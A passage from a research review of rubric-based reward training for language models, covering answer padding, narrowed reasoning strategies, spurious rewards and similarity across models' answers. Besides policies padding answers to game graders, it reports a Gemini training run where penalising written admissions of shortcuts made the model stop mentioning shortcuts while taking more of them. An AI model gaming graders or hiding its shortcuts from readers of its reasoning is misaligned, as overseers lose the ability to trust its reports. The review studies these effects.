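Appropriateness fell whichever model judged it, but the size of the fall varied. It fell by 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main judge, by 19 with GPT-5.6-luna, and by 8 with a model from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with doctors' verdicts almost as well as doctors agreed with each other, though it did noticeably worse on complex responses.

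ProRubric's final score is still 17 points below the starting model's. In a repeat of the training, additive scoring cut appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. With ProRubric, it was still 50.3 at step 50 but had fallen to 35.3 by step 300. ProRubric still adds the groups' scores together, so extra material still raises the total.

The experiment also supports the idea that criteria are missing. The researchers kept additive scoring but added one criterion, that an answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose to 34.2, nearly as high as with grouping. They treat this result as separate from their method because the new criterion closely resembles what the doctors' criteria test. But adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1, higher than either change alone, so both explanations are probably partly right.

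### Adding the missing criteria during training

An extra criterion can help only with faults that someone has foreseen. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) look for new faults as they appear in the model during training. Their example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that rewards saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about solubility gets the same full score as one without it.

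At each step, the method compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version. A language model lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into new criteria, usually about eight per prompt. Some of these targeted padding directly, such as a criterion that the response avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration."

They also give a mathematical reason to expect missing criteria to matter. Suppose true quality is a weighted sum of all the relevant criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them. Then

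error in the training update ≤ typical size of the policy's gradient × total weight of the missing criteria

The gradient describes how the probability of an answer changes as training adjusts the model. The error is the difference between the update the full list of criteria would give and the one the rubric gives. Adding the right criteria lowers the upper bound on this error, but the formula does not show that real errors come near that bound. The formula also assumes that quality is a sum, which critics of additive scoring deny. If a wrong decision makes the rest of an answer worthless, adding up the scores would give the wrong result even with a complete list.

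Their results contain a clear sign of padding. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written rubrics raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%, but the length-corrected rate barely changed, from 28.2% to 28.0%. Adding new criteria during training raised the two rates to 55.0% and 30.4%, so most, but not all, of the further gain also came with longer answers.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) revises the rubrics for a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. A second model reads the search results and several of the first model's reports, then proposes criteria that reward useful discoveries and penalize bad habits. One such habit was copying retrieved text word for word to improve the citation score. The method drops criteria that give every report the same score and keeps those whose scores vary most between reports.

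Training without these revisions lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. All three benchmarks use rubrics, so their scores are weak evidence of whether a reader would find the reports padded. The source of the criteria mattered too. In a shorter experiment with fixed rubrics, the HealthBench score fell from 37.5 to 34.8 with rubrics a model wrote without searching, but was almost unchanged at 37.9 with rubrics it based on search results.

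### Charging for surplus sentences

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, compare an ordinary rubric score to recall, the share of wanted things that a search finds. A search that returns everything has perfect recall, so people who evaluate search engines also measure precision, the share of results that are wanted. Their reward, FORK, does the same for the sentences of an answer:

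precision = sentences that are both necessary and correct / all sentences

reward = (1 + b²) × precision × coverage / (b² × precision + coverage)

A value of b above 1 gives more weight to coverage. A judge decides which sentences are necessary by first matching them to the rubric. Sentences that address the same criterion split one point of credit equally, so three sentences that all recommend a regular bedtime get a third of a point each. The judge then sets a threshold and counts sentences with less credit as unnecessary.

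Suppose an answer to the sleep question has ten sentences, five of them necessary and correct, and covers 80% of the rubric. With b = 1, its reward is 0.62. Adding ten more sentences raises coverage to 90%, but only one of them is necessary and correct. An ordinary rubric reward would rise from 0.8 to 0.9, while this one falls to 0.45 because precision drops from 0.5 to 0.3.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the medical prompts that Mahmoud and colleagues had used, and tested several competing fixes under the same conditions. GPT-5.4 graded the results. To calculate win rates, it compared whole answers with the starting model's answers, without seeing the rubric.

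| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Coverage, more weight on absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Coverage, criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
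| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK (b = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The paper's main result is a rise in the win rate from 10.6% to 68.0%, and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench. The lower figure in each pair is for Rezaei and colleagues' method, the strongest of the coverage-only repairs. Ordinary coverage training, the standard method, had win rates of only 3.1% and 7.1%.

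This is the most direct comparison of the rival explanations. The two general criteria required exactly what FORK rewards, that every part of an answer be necessary and correct, but they barely helped, whereas one general criterion helped a good deal in the ProRubric experiments. The weights may explain the difference. The ProRubric researchers gave their criterion between a sixth and a third of the total weight. If Ryu and colleagues' two criteria had ordinary weights in a rubric with about 30 items, the policy could ignore them and lose little reward. Naming a fault in the rubric is apparently not enough unless the penalty is large compared with the reward gained from padding.

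How the two scores are combined also matters. When Ryu and colleagues used the plain average of precision and coverage, coverage fell to 26.2%, because high precision could make up for leaving things out. FORK's formula limits this because a very low score on either part pulls down the whole reward.

The judge's instructions, which came from Mahmoud and colleagues' study, may favour FORK's short answers because they tell the judge to mark down long lists with errors. With a different prompt, FORK still beat the starting model 84.8% of the time. A precision formula is not the only way to stop padding. Rewarding a judge's overall preference gave almost as high a win rate, although the answers covered less of the rubric.

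A less obvious risk is that FORK might make answers more alike even as they become shorter. It judges whether a sentence is necessary by the rubric, so it counts a correct and useful sentence as surplus if the rubric's writer overlooked the point. A policy could therefore learn to write only what the rubric mentions. Ryu and colleagues did not measure variety, so whether this happens is unknown.

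### Changing which criteria count

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random 30% to 50% of the rubric at each training step, rather than adding or grouping criteria. It uses the same selection for every answer to a prompt so that the scores remain comparable. On average, each criterion keeps its relative influence. The idea is that a trick aimed at one criterion raises the score only some of the time, while a generally better answer keeps its advantage whichever criteria remain.

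GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen3-8B's answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about 20 times as much, rescored them every 20 steps. When training used all the criteria, the stronger judge's score on hard medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Dropout, which ignored about half the criteria, raised the stronger judge's average late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

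The medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, and two runs at the same dropout rate scored 23.1% and 26.2%, against 23.2% without dropout. The science gain is larger but comes from single runs. The best scores during training were nearly the same with and without dropout. In science, stopping the run without dropout at its peak of 67.5% would have given a score ten points above the average late in training with dropout. A developer would need the expensive judge to know when to stop, though that judge would need to check far fewer answers than the training judge does.

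This study provides some of the clearest evidence that rubric training can make answers formulaic as well as padded. Yang and colleagues report that answers from late in the ordinary runs consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and that every late science answer reached the length limit. The policy also became more predictable, with entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, averaging 0.295 in science, against 0.347 with dropout. Together, the lower entropy and repeated headers suggest a template, although entropy doesn't measure how similar two finished answers are.

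The rubrics themselves may be partly responsible for the padding. One medical prompt asks for the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common partial dislocation. One sentence would answer it, but the rubric requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit," a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament laxity," even though it also requires a brief answer. In cases like this, the policy pads because the rubric requires it. Adding criteria or preventing compensation would not help unless someone also removed the criteria that require padding.

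Several criteria in that rubric also require the same age range in different words. If dropout removes each of two near-duplicates half the time, it removes both only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria as a block. The stronger judge gave higher scores in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain is doubtful because it came from the medical setting they had run twice, and the earlier pair of runs gave the opposite result.

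Xia and colleagues focus on criteria that a rubric contains but the policy neglects. In chat training, conciseness was one of the qualities that declined. The rubrics included criteria for conciseness, but these carried too little weight to offset the many items that reward saying more.

Their repair divides the chat criteria into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. It measures how many standard deviations each answer is above or below its group's average on each dimension, then averages the dimensions equally. A dimension with two criteria thus has as much influence as one with eight. Late in training, this raised the average score on Arena-Hard from 67.4 to 72.5, while dropout reached 69.5. At the last checkpoint, answers averaged 4,496 in length instead of 5,180, but were still getting longer.

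When Xia and colleagues weighted the dimensions equally but averaged the raw scores without standardising them, the result fell to 64.8, probably because dimensions with widely spread scores dominated the average. Yang and colleagues tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most, and it did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Shao and colleagues also favour such criteria, but they keep replacing them, so the policy has less time to exploit any one of them.

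An overall judgment helped here too. Training on a Skywork reward model's score instead of the rubric raised the Arena-Hard score to 77.1, and combining the reward model's score with the balanced rubric raised it to 79.6. The reward model may capture qualities the rubric omits. But it also has an advantage on Arena-Hard, because the benchmark relies on a judge's comparisons of whole answers, which are close to what a reward model learns to predict.

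### Results in science, dialogue and writing

Most of these failures come from medicine, where a missed decision can outweigh everything else in the answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies the same additive training to four domains. Appropriateness here is the average score on four general criteria: whether the answer addresses the main request first, suits the user's situation, avoids needless material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns show how often a judge without a rubric preferred the starting model, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

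| Domain | Change in appropriateness | Reward for naming an item | Starting model preferred (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | Starting model preferred (GPT-5.6-luna) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | +7.3 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −0.8 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | +2.4 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +1.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The judges of the science answers disagree almost completely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers, although it failed nearly all of them when asked separately about needless material. It evidently gave more weight to their completeness than to their extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. Whether training made the science answers worse therefore depends on what the reader wants. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of the literature, ProRubric scored slightly lower than additive scoring, 61.1 against 62.9.

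The science results also show that padding can have substance. The science criteria often require a derivation, so just naming a concept earned nothing. Adding correct but unrequested material still raised the reward by 10.8 points, compared with 22.7 in medicine. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered little of the lost appropriateness in science, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered about two thirds. Additive scoring alone therefore explains the padding less well in science than in medicine.

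The writing results are the hardest to reconcile with any of the explanations. The writing rubrics rewarded unrequested material with a gain of 18.9 points, almost as much as the medical rubrics did, yet both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained model. Scores on WritingBench also rose, from 49.2 to 64.6. A writing model may work the extra material into the piece instead of attaching it at the end, but the researchers leave the question open. Length can also make a story richer, while a worried parent reading medical advice needs to find the instruction quickly. The judges compared pieces with each other, so their preference doesn't show whether the trained model's stories had become more alike.

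The rubrics differed along with the tasks. Science prompts had an average of 7.5 criteria, some with negative weights, while the other domains had 27 to 32, all with positive weights. Researchers could test whether the padding depends on the subject or the rubric by writing both kinds of rubric for the same medical and science prompts and training a model on each kind.

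## Whether grading narrows reasoning as well as style

Many of the science rubrics in those experiments asked for a derivation, and a policy earned no credit for just naming a concept. But a derivation can also be formulaic, either because the model applies the same plan to every problem or because it writes steps that earn credit from a grader but play no part in reaching the answer. Several studies suggest that training on checked answers reduces the number of methods a model uses on a given problem, but there is much less direct evidence that grading produces either kind of formulaic reasoning.

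### How to recognise formulaic reasoning

To show that the first 100 odd numbers add up to 10,000, a model could use the formula for an evenly spaced series, prove by induction that the first n odd numbers add up to n², or picture each odd number as an L-shaped border that makes a square one unit larger. These are three different methods, but rewording the induction doesn't make it a new one. To apply this distinction, *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tells an LLM judge to group solutions by their mathematical mechanism and ignore surface features.

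A model may use the same method every time on one problem because that method suits the problem. To show that it follows the same plan whatever the problem, researchers would have to give it problems that look alike but need different methods, and see whether it switches. Most of the evidence comes from counting the methods a model uses on each problem, which is easier.

Steps written for a grader need a different test. Researchers can change or delete a step, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes. If it never does, the step probably did not matter, although the model may instead have corrected for the change.

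### Checked answers and graded steps

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a score of 1 or 0. The steps are not graded separately, but the training algorithm GRPO uses the overall score to adjust the probability of every token in the response, so a wrong step becomes more likely when the answer happens to be right.

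Other developers have a judge read the reasoning. *Genesis* (2026) makes the usual argument that a weighted sum of rubric scores can distinguish a well-supported solution from one that reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning, while a check of the final answer can't. The judge in *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) gives marks from 0 to 10 for qualities such as understanding the problem, connecting the steps and justifying the answer, and a correct answer can still get a low mark. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives each step its own rubric reward.

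Training with a program that checks only the answer doesn't favor any way of writing, but it may make the model rely more on whichever method already works most often. If a judge reads the steps, training can correct bad reasoning, but it can also reward reasoning for how it looks.

### One try or many

Researchers often measure the range of a model's abilities with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, then for that problem

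pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that model A solves every problem half the time, while model B always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Tries per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 60% |

B is better for a user who asks only once, but A overtakes it on the second try, so A is better for anyone who can check the answers and try again. A developer who looked only at the first row would count a change from A to B as progress, even though B can no longer solve 40% of the problems.

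Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this change in real models. They compared starting models with versions trained on checked answers, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one try, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the largest starting model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version did. In one of the researchers' own training runs, the share of training problems solved in one try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries gradually fell.

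A model with 256 tries might guess a numerical answer correctly, so Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning. They took the school mathematics problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The starting model solved 25 of these, with at least one valid line of reasoning for 24, and the trained model solved 25, with at least one for 23. The pattern was the same in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

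Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach but does not give it new ways of reasoning. Their evidence for the second claim is thinner. The starting model gave the trained model's answers fairly high probability, but they tested this on only two competition problems. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, beat its own starting model at every number of tries. Later training can therefore widen the range of problems a model can solve when the examples contain reasoning new to it.

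### Why a common method gains on a rare one

The formula in the first section predicts no such loss, because every correct answer scores 1 and answers with equal scores keep their relative frequencies. But the formula assumes a KL penalty, which developers often leave out when they train on checked answers.

Without the penalty, a common method can pull ahead of an equally good one. Suppose a model solves a problem by induction 40% of the time and with a picture 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. In the simplest form of the algorithm, each approach has an adjustable number, its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number, and an average training step changes the number by

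step size × frequency × (reward − average reward)

The average reward is 0.5. With a step size of 1, induction gains 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the picture gains 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The odds of induction against the picture rise from 4:1 to about 4.6:1, even though both methods always work, and they rise again on the next step.

This suggests that a KL penalty should help, but when Yue and colleagues added a small one, the model did about as well on the first try as it did without the penalty, and much worse over 128 tries. They also raised the trained model's sampling randomness to match the starting model's, and it still solved fewer problems than the starting model over many tries. So a loss of randomness explains only part of the narrowing.

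Other researchers dispute the broader conclusion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting abilities if developers plan which problems it sees and when. *rSIM* (2025) trained small Qwen models on mathematics and reports that those that already used strategies such as self-reflection learned to use more of them and became more accurate. The smallest models, which had used no such strategies, improved little. But *rSIM* counted how often strategies appear in the reasoning, and a model that routinely adds a self-check to every solution would score well on that count.

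### Counting methods instead of solved problems

Pass@k counts solved problems, so a model could keep a high score while using only one method per problem. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts the methods. It compares Qwen3-14B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each model answered 240 questions 16 times, and a language model described the strategy behind every answer and grouped the descriptions into "routes." The trained model used fewer routes per question, but some of its routes did not appear in the starting model's 16 answers.

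Those extra routes may not be new. If the starting model takes a route 2% of the time, there is a 72% chance that none of 16 answers will use it. Researchers would need far more samples, or a direct measure of the route's probability under the starting model, to show that training had created it. The evidence that the number of routes fell is stronger, because the comparison used equal numbers of answers from both models.

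*DyJR* (2026) tests whether training has to cause this loss. Its method stores correct answers from the last eight training steps and penalises the model if they become improbable. An LLM judge found two or more strategies on 12% of problems after ordinary GRPO training, compared with 58% after training with DyJR. Neither figure is compared with the starting model, and both depend on how a single LLM judge distinguishes strategies.

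The model trained with DyJR was more accurate as well as more varied. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 18.6% on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 29.8% after GRPO and 34.1% with DyJR. Adding a bonus for less predictable wording to GRPO left its score almost unchanged, at 29.7%. Making a model more random apparently helps less than keeping alternatives that have worked. However, the higher accuracy may not come from the extra strategies, since learning from recent successes could help in other ways.

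*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) uses "strategy collapse" to mean that a model relies mostly on a few ways of solving problems. In its science examples, ordinary training also produced reasoning that repeatedly went back over settled questions and sometimes never finished. The repetition resembles the padding in rubric-trained answers, but the training used no rubric. The examples don't show how common the problem is.

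Models already in use have a wider range, but they still miss methods that people know. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares the strategies found by four of these models with 55 that people had posted on Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. After three runs, Gemini had found 39 of the 55, DeepSeek 38, GPT 35 and Claude 30. The models also found valid strategies that the human set lacked. Each further round of sampling added fewer strategies, with the four models' combined total, including strategies outside the human set, rising from 144 to 167 and then to 177. The comparison doesn't show what grading did, because it has no versions of the models from before training. The human set is also a demanding standard, since it pools the ideas of many people.

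### Gains from a box around the answer

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. One reward went to any answer, right or wrong, that put something in a box, the usual way to mark a final result. Another went to half of all answers at random. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems.

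| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the starting model's 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A reward for format alone brought nearly half the gain of a reward for correct answers. Rewarding a model for boxing its answer, or at random, cannot teach it mathematics, so the training must have brought out something it could already do. Shao, Li and colleagues identified one such habit, reasoning in Python code that the model could not run. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training raised the share of solutions with code from 65% to about 90% or more, even with the uninformative rewards.

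The habit of writing code cannot account for the whole gain. If every solution had contained code and the success rate of such solutions had stayed the same, the score would have risen 11.5 points, from 49.4% to 60.9%. Training with the random reward raised it by 21.4 points. It must have improved the solutions in other ways, perhaps by getting the model to finish them and present an answer that the scoring program could read.

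A revised version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to a limit in the GRPO algorithm on how far one update can move a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 90% can rise by a factor of only 1.11 before it reaches 100%, so the upper limit never affects it, but the lower limit can stop it from falling. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, so this imbalance makes common habits more common and can make a model more predictable even when the grader has no preferences.

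The result is specific to certain models. Spurious rewards nearly always failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, which had different habits to amplify, and made some of them worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the large gains to contamination, meaning that Qwen's earlier training had included test problems, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that training with spurious rewards activates memorised answers. Shao, Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Format, wrong-answer and random rewards each added about 10 points on a 2024 mathematics competition. On the 2025 competition, which could not have been in Qwen's training data, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives less weight to contamination, because its own training data did not appear among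 Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, and attributes the effect of random rewards mainly to a change in how predictable the model is.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more simply that researchers should compare trained models with well-prompted starting models, because a few worked examples can improve results without any training. Qwen2.5-Math is very sensitive to its prompt, so some of the 13.8-point gain from rewarding boxed answers may only reflect better compliance with instructions. The experiment shows that a format reward can raise a benchmark score, but not whether it improves or damages reasoning in general.

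### When the grader reads the reasoning

None of these results involves a judge that grades the written steps, and evidence about such judges is scarce. Most studies that count methods use models trained with rewards for correct answers, while studies that grade reasoning are mainly about making it more accurate. A suitable experiment would train two copies of the same model on the same problems, rewarding one for correct answers and the other for its written steps. It would then count the methods each copy uses and alter the steps to see which ones affect the answer.

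General criteria such as those in *Correct Is Not Enough* could encourage a template. A policy might begin every solution by restating the quantities and end with a sentence about checking the result, whether or not it had done so. A careful judge would not credit that sentence, but weak judges often credit what an answer only implies, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with medical rubrics.

In *From Outcomes to Strategies*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2026) tie the grade more closely to results. They separate the plan, such as which theorem to use, from the detailed working, and define a plan's value as the chance that a given model will reach a correct solution by following it. A reward model learns to estimate this value, partly from trial solutions, and then scores the plan alone. Because the value depends on the problem, a stock plan should score badly where it doesn't work. This design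 could still narrow a model's methods. If one plan succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, the first always gets the higher score, although both are useful.

The clearest case of harm from grading written reasoning came from an accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, was mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them.

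The penalty mostly made the model mention shortcuts less, rather than take fewer of them. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects a real increase in shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

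This was one small run that did not contribute to any released model. It shows that grading can make what a model writes differ from what it does, an extreme form of the second kind of formulaic reasoning. It does not show that a rubric for clear or coherent steps would do the same, because the penalty targeted an admission, not a layout. Such accidents have also happened at Anthropic, according to the title of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning).

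### What an original proof can show

An original proof is the strongest kind of evidence that heavily trained models can go beyond familiar routines. A model that solves an open problem can't have recalled a finished solution, and a lucky guess at the answer wouldn't give it a complete proof.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues mostly tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so their results do not set a limit on what larger or newer systems can discover. Their comparison is still relevant, because a proof alone does not show how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning and how much from the starting model, its size or the way researchers used it. Separating these would require testing the same model before and after that training.

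A new result also does not always require a new method. A model might find a new result by applying a known technique to more cases than people had time to try. A problem needs only one successful proof, so a model could solve it even if it made hundreds of very similar attempts.

The kind of grader matters too. A program that checks every step of a formal proof accepts or rejects it on validity alone, regardless of its method or style. If a model trained with such a program finds an original proof, that is good evidence that training on checked results can allow original work. It is much weaker evidence about training in which a judge scores how convincing the reasoning looks.

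## The style and variety of models in public use

Researchers who study released models usually can't compare them before and after grading, as they could in a training experiment, because companies rarely publish their reward signals or the versions from before training. They can measure how alike the answers are, but they mostly have to infer the cause. In the best-traced exception, OpenAI investigated its own training after its models picked up an odd habit.

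### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. The habit had not shown up as a drop in test scores. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked them to include the word. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

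Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and most came from "Nerdy," one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, asked for playful language and described the world as complex and strange. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions could explain some of this, since a model told to be playful might mention goblins without any special training.

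Staff then examined the training rewards by comparing the scores of outputs for the same task with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the difference. The outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, in which case the reward was for playfulness rather than for the goblins themselves. The word could spread either way, since training can reinforce every token in a high-scoring answer.

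The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. During training, however, creature words also became more common in samples without those instructions, rising by nearly the same percentage from a much lower base. The same model answers under every personality, so a change made for one can affect the others.

Later models could also pick up the habit from earlier models' outputs, because developers reuse some of them for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, then, on further investigation, others with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause, so the old reward and the reused examples may both have contributed.

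OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also added an instruction to suppress these words for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent. It did not report retraining a model with only the reward changed, which would have been the decisive test. The planted-bias experiments on rubrics did change only the reward, however, and a small model learned a stock closing phrase in much the same way.

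The case is strong evidence that a reward for style can put a verbal habit into a product, and that the habit can spread beyond the setting where developers wanted it. It provides little evidence about the substance of the answers. A goblin metaphor can explain a software bug as well as any other metaphor, and OpenAI published no measure of whether answers containing one were less accurate or harder to follow.

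### Fifty answers to one prompt

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) claim in *Artificial Hivemind* that different companies' models give strikingly similar answers even when a question has no single right one. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and chose 100 for close study. More than 70 models answered each of the 100 prompts 50 times, and the main results cover 25 of those models.

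Jiang and colleagues compared answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction. It is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For each model and prompt, they averaged the similarity over all pairs of answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

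Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, and some shared whole phrases. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our." Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, though they come from the same company.

In the same study, 25 people rated each of 750 answers, and 25 people compared each of 500 pairs. Reward models and LLM judges matched the average human rating noticeably less well when people considered answers about equally good or disagreed about them. Part of this is unavoidable, because nearly equal answers leave little difference to predict and an average of divided opinions is unreliable. The errors still matter in training, because if a reward model gives different scores to two answers that people like equally, the policy will learn to favour one of them for no good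 reason.

Jiang and colleagues did not test whether grading caused the similarity. They list pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination among the possible causes and leave the question to later work.

### A stricter comparison

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to different prompts, which is typically between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher than that, because they share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. *Artificial Hivemind* describes the different-prompt pairs as only a reference for the scale.

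In a more demanding comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of answers from the original study that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as one metaphor of time as a river and another of time as a thief. They identified different ideas in two ways, by having a language model label each answer and by grouping the answers' embeddings. The typical similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72.

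| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs from one model (Jiang and colleagues) | 81% | 61.2% |
| Different ideas, by grouped embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, by a language model's labels | 54% | 20% |

The first row comes from a sampling method that Jiang and colleagues hoped would produce more varied answers. Some pairs of different ideas also scored above 0.8, so the original threshold overstates how often models repeat themselves. But pairs of the models' answers passed it two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did, so the models still repeat themselves a good deal.

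The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported two visible clusters of answers, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver." Schaeffer and colleagues put a nearly identical request to 15 newer models, 50 times each, and had a language model label the metaphors in each answer. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, sculptors in 18.4%, pickpockets in 16.4% and weavers in 13.6%, with some answers offering several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that used only one, 85.1% chose the river, so two of them picked at random would both be about a river 72% of the time.

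In the original study's data, rivers appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in only 3.3%. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but correcting it makes the answers look more concentrated, with one dominant idea and many rare ones. Time was also a favourable example for the original claim, because it was among the least varied of the 12 topics by most of the measures Schaeffer and colleagues used to rank them.

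The researchers also tested whether users or companies could get more variety by changing only the prompt. Five rewordings, including asking for an original metaphor without clichés and telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, generally spread the embeddings out. With the poet instruction, the effective number of independent directions in which the answers varied rose from 43.7 to 120.2. Among answers that the labelling model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings.

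Schaeffer and colleagues found little change in the effective number of ideas, meaning how many equally common ideas would give the same spread. It was 3.3 with the plain request and 4.0 with the poet instruction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The labelling model failed to classify 39% to 45% of the answers to the strongest rewordings, up from 20%. Those answers may contain fresher metaphors or just muddier ones, but nobody rated their quality. Prompting makes the obvious answer less dominant, which is useful, but these results don't establish that it brings back a wide range of good ideas.

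### Comparing models with people

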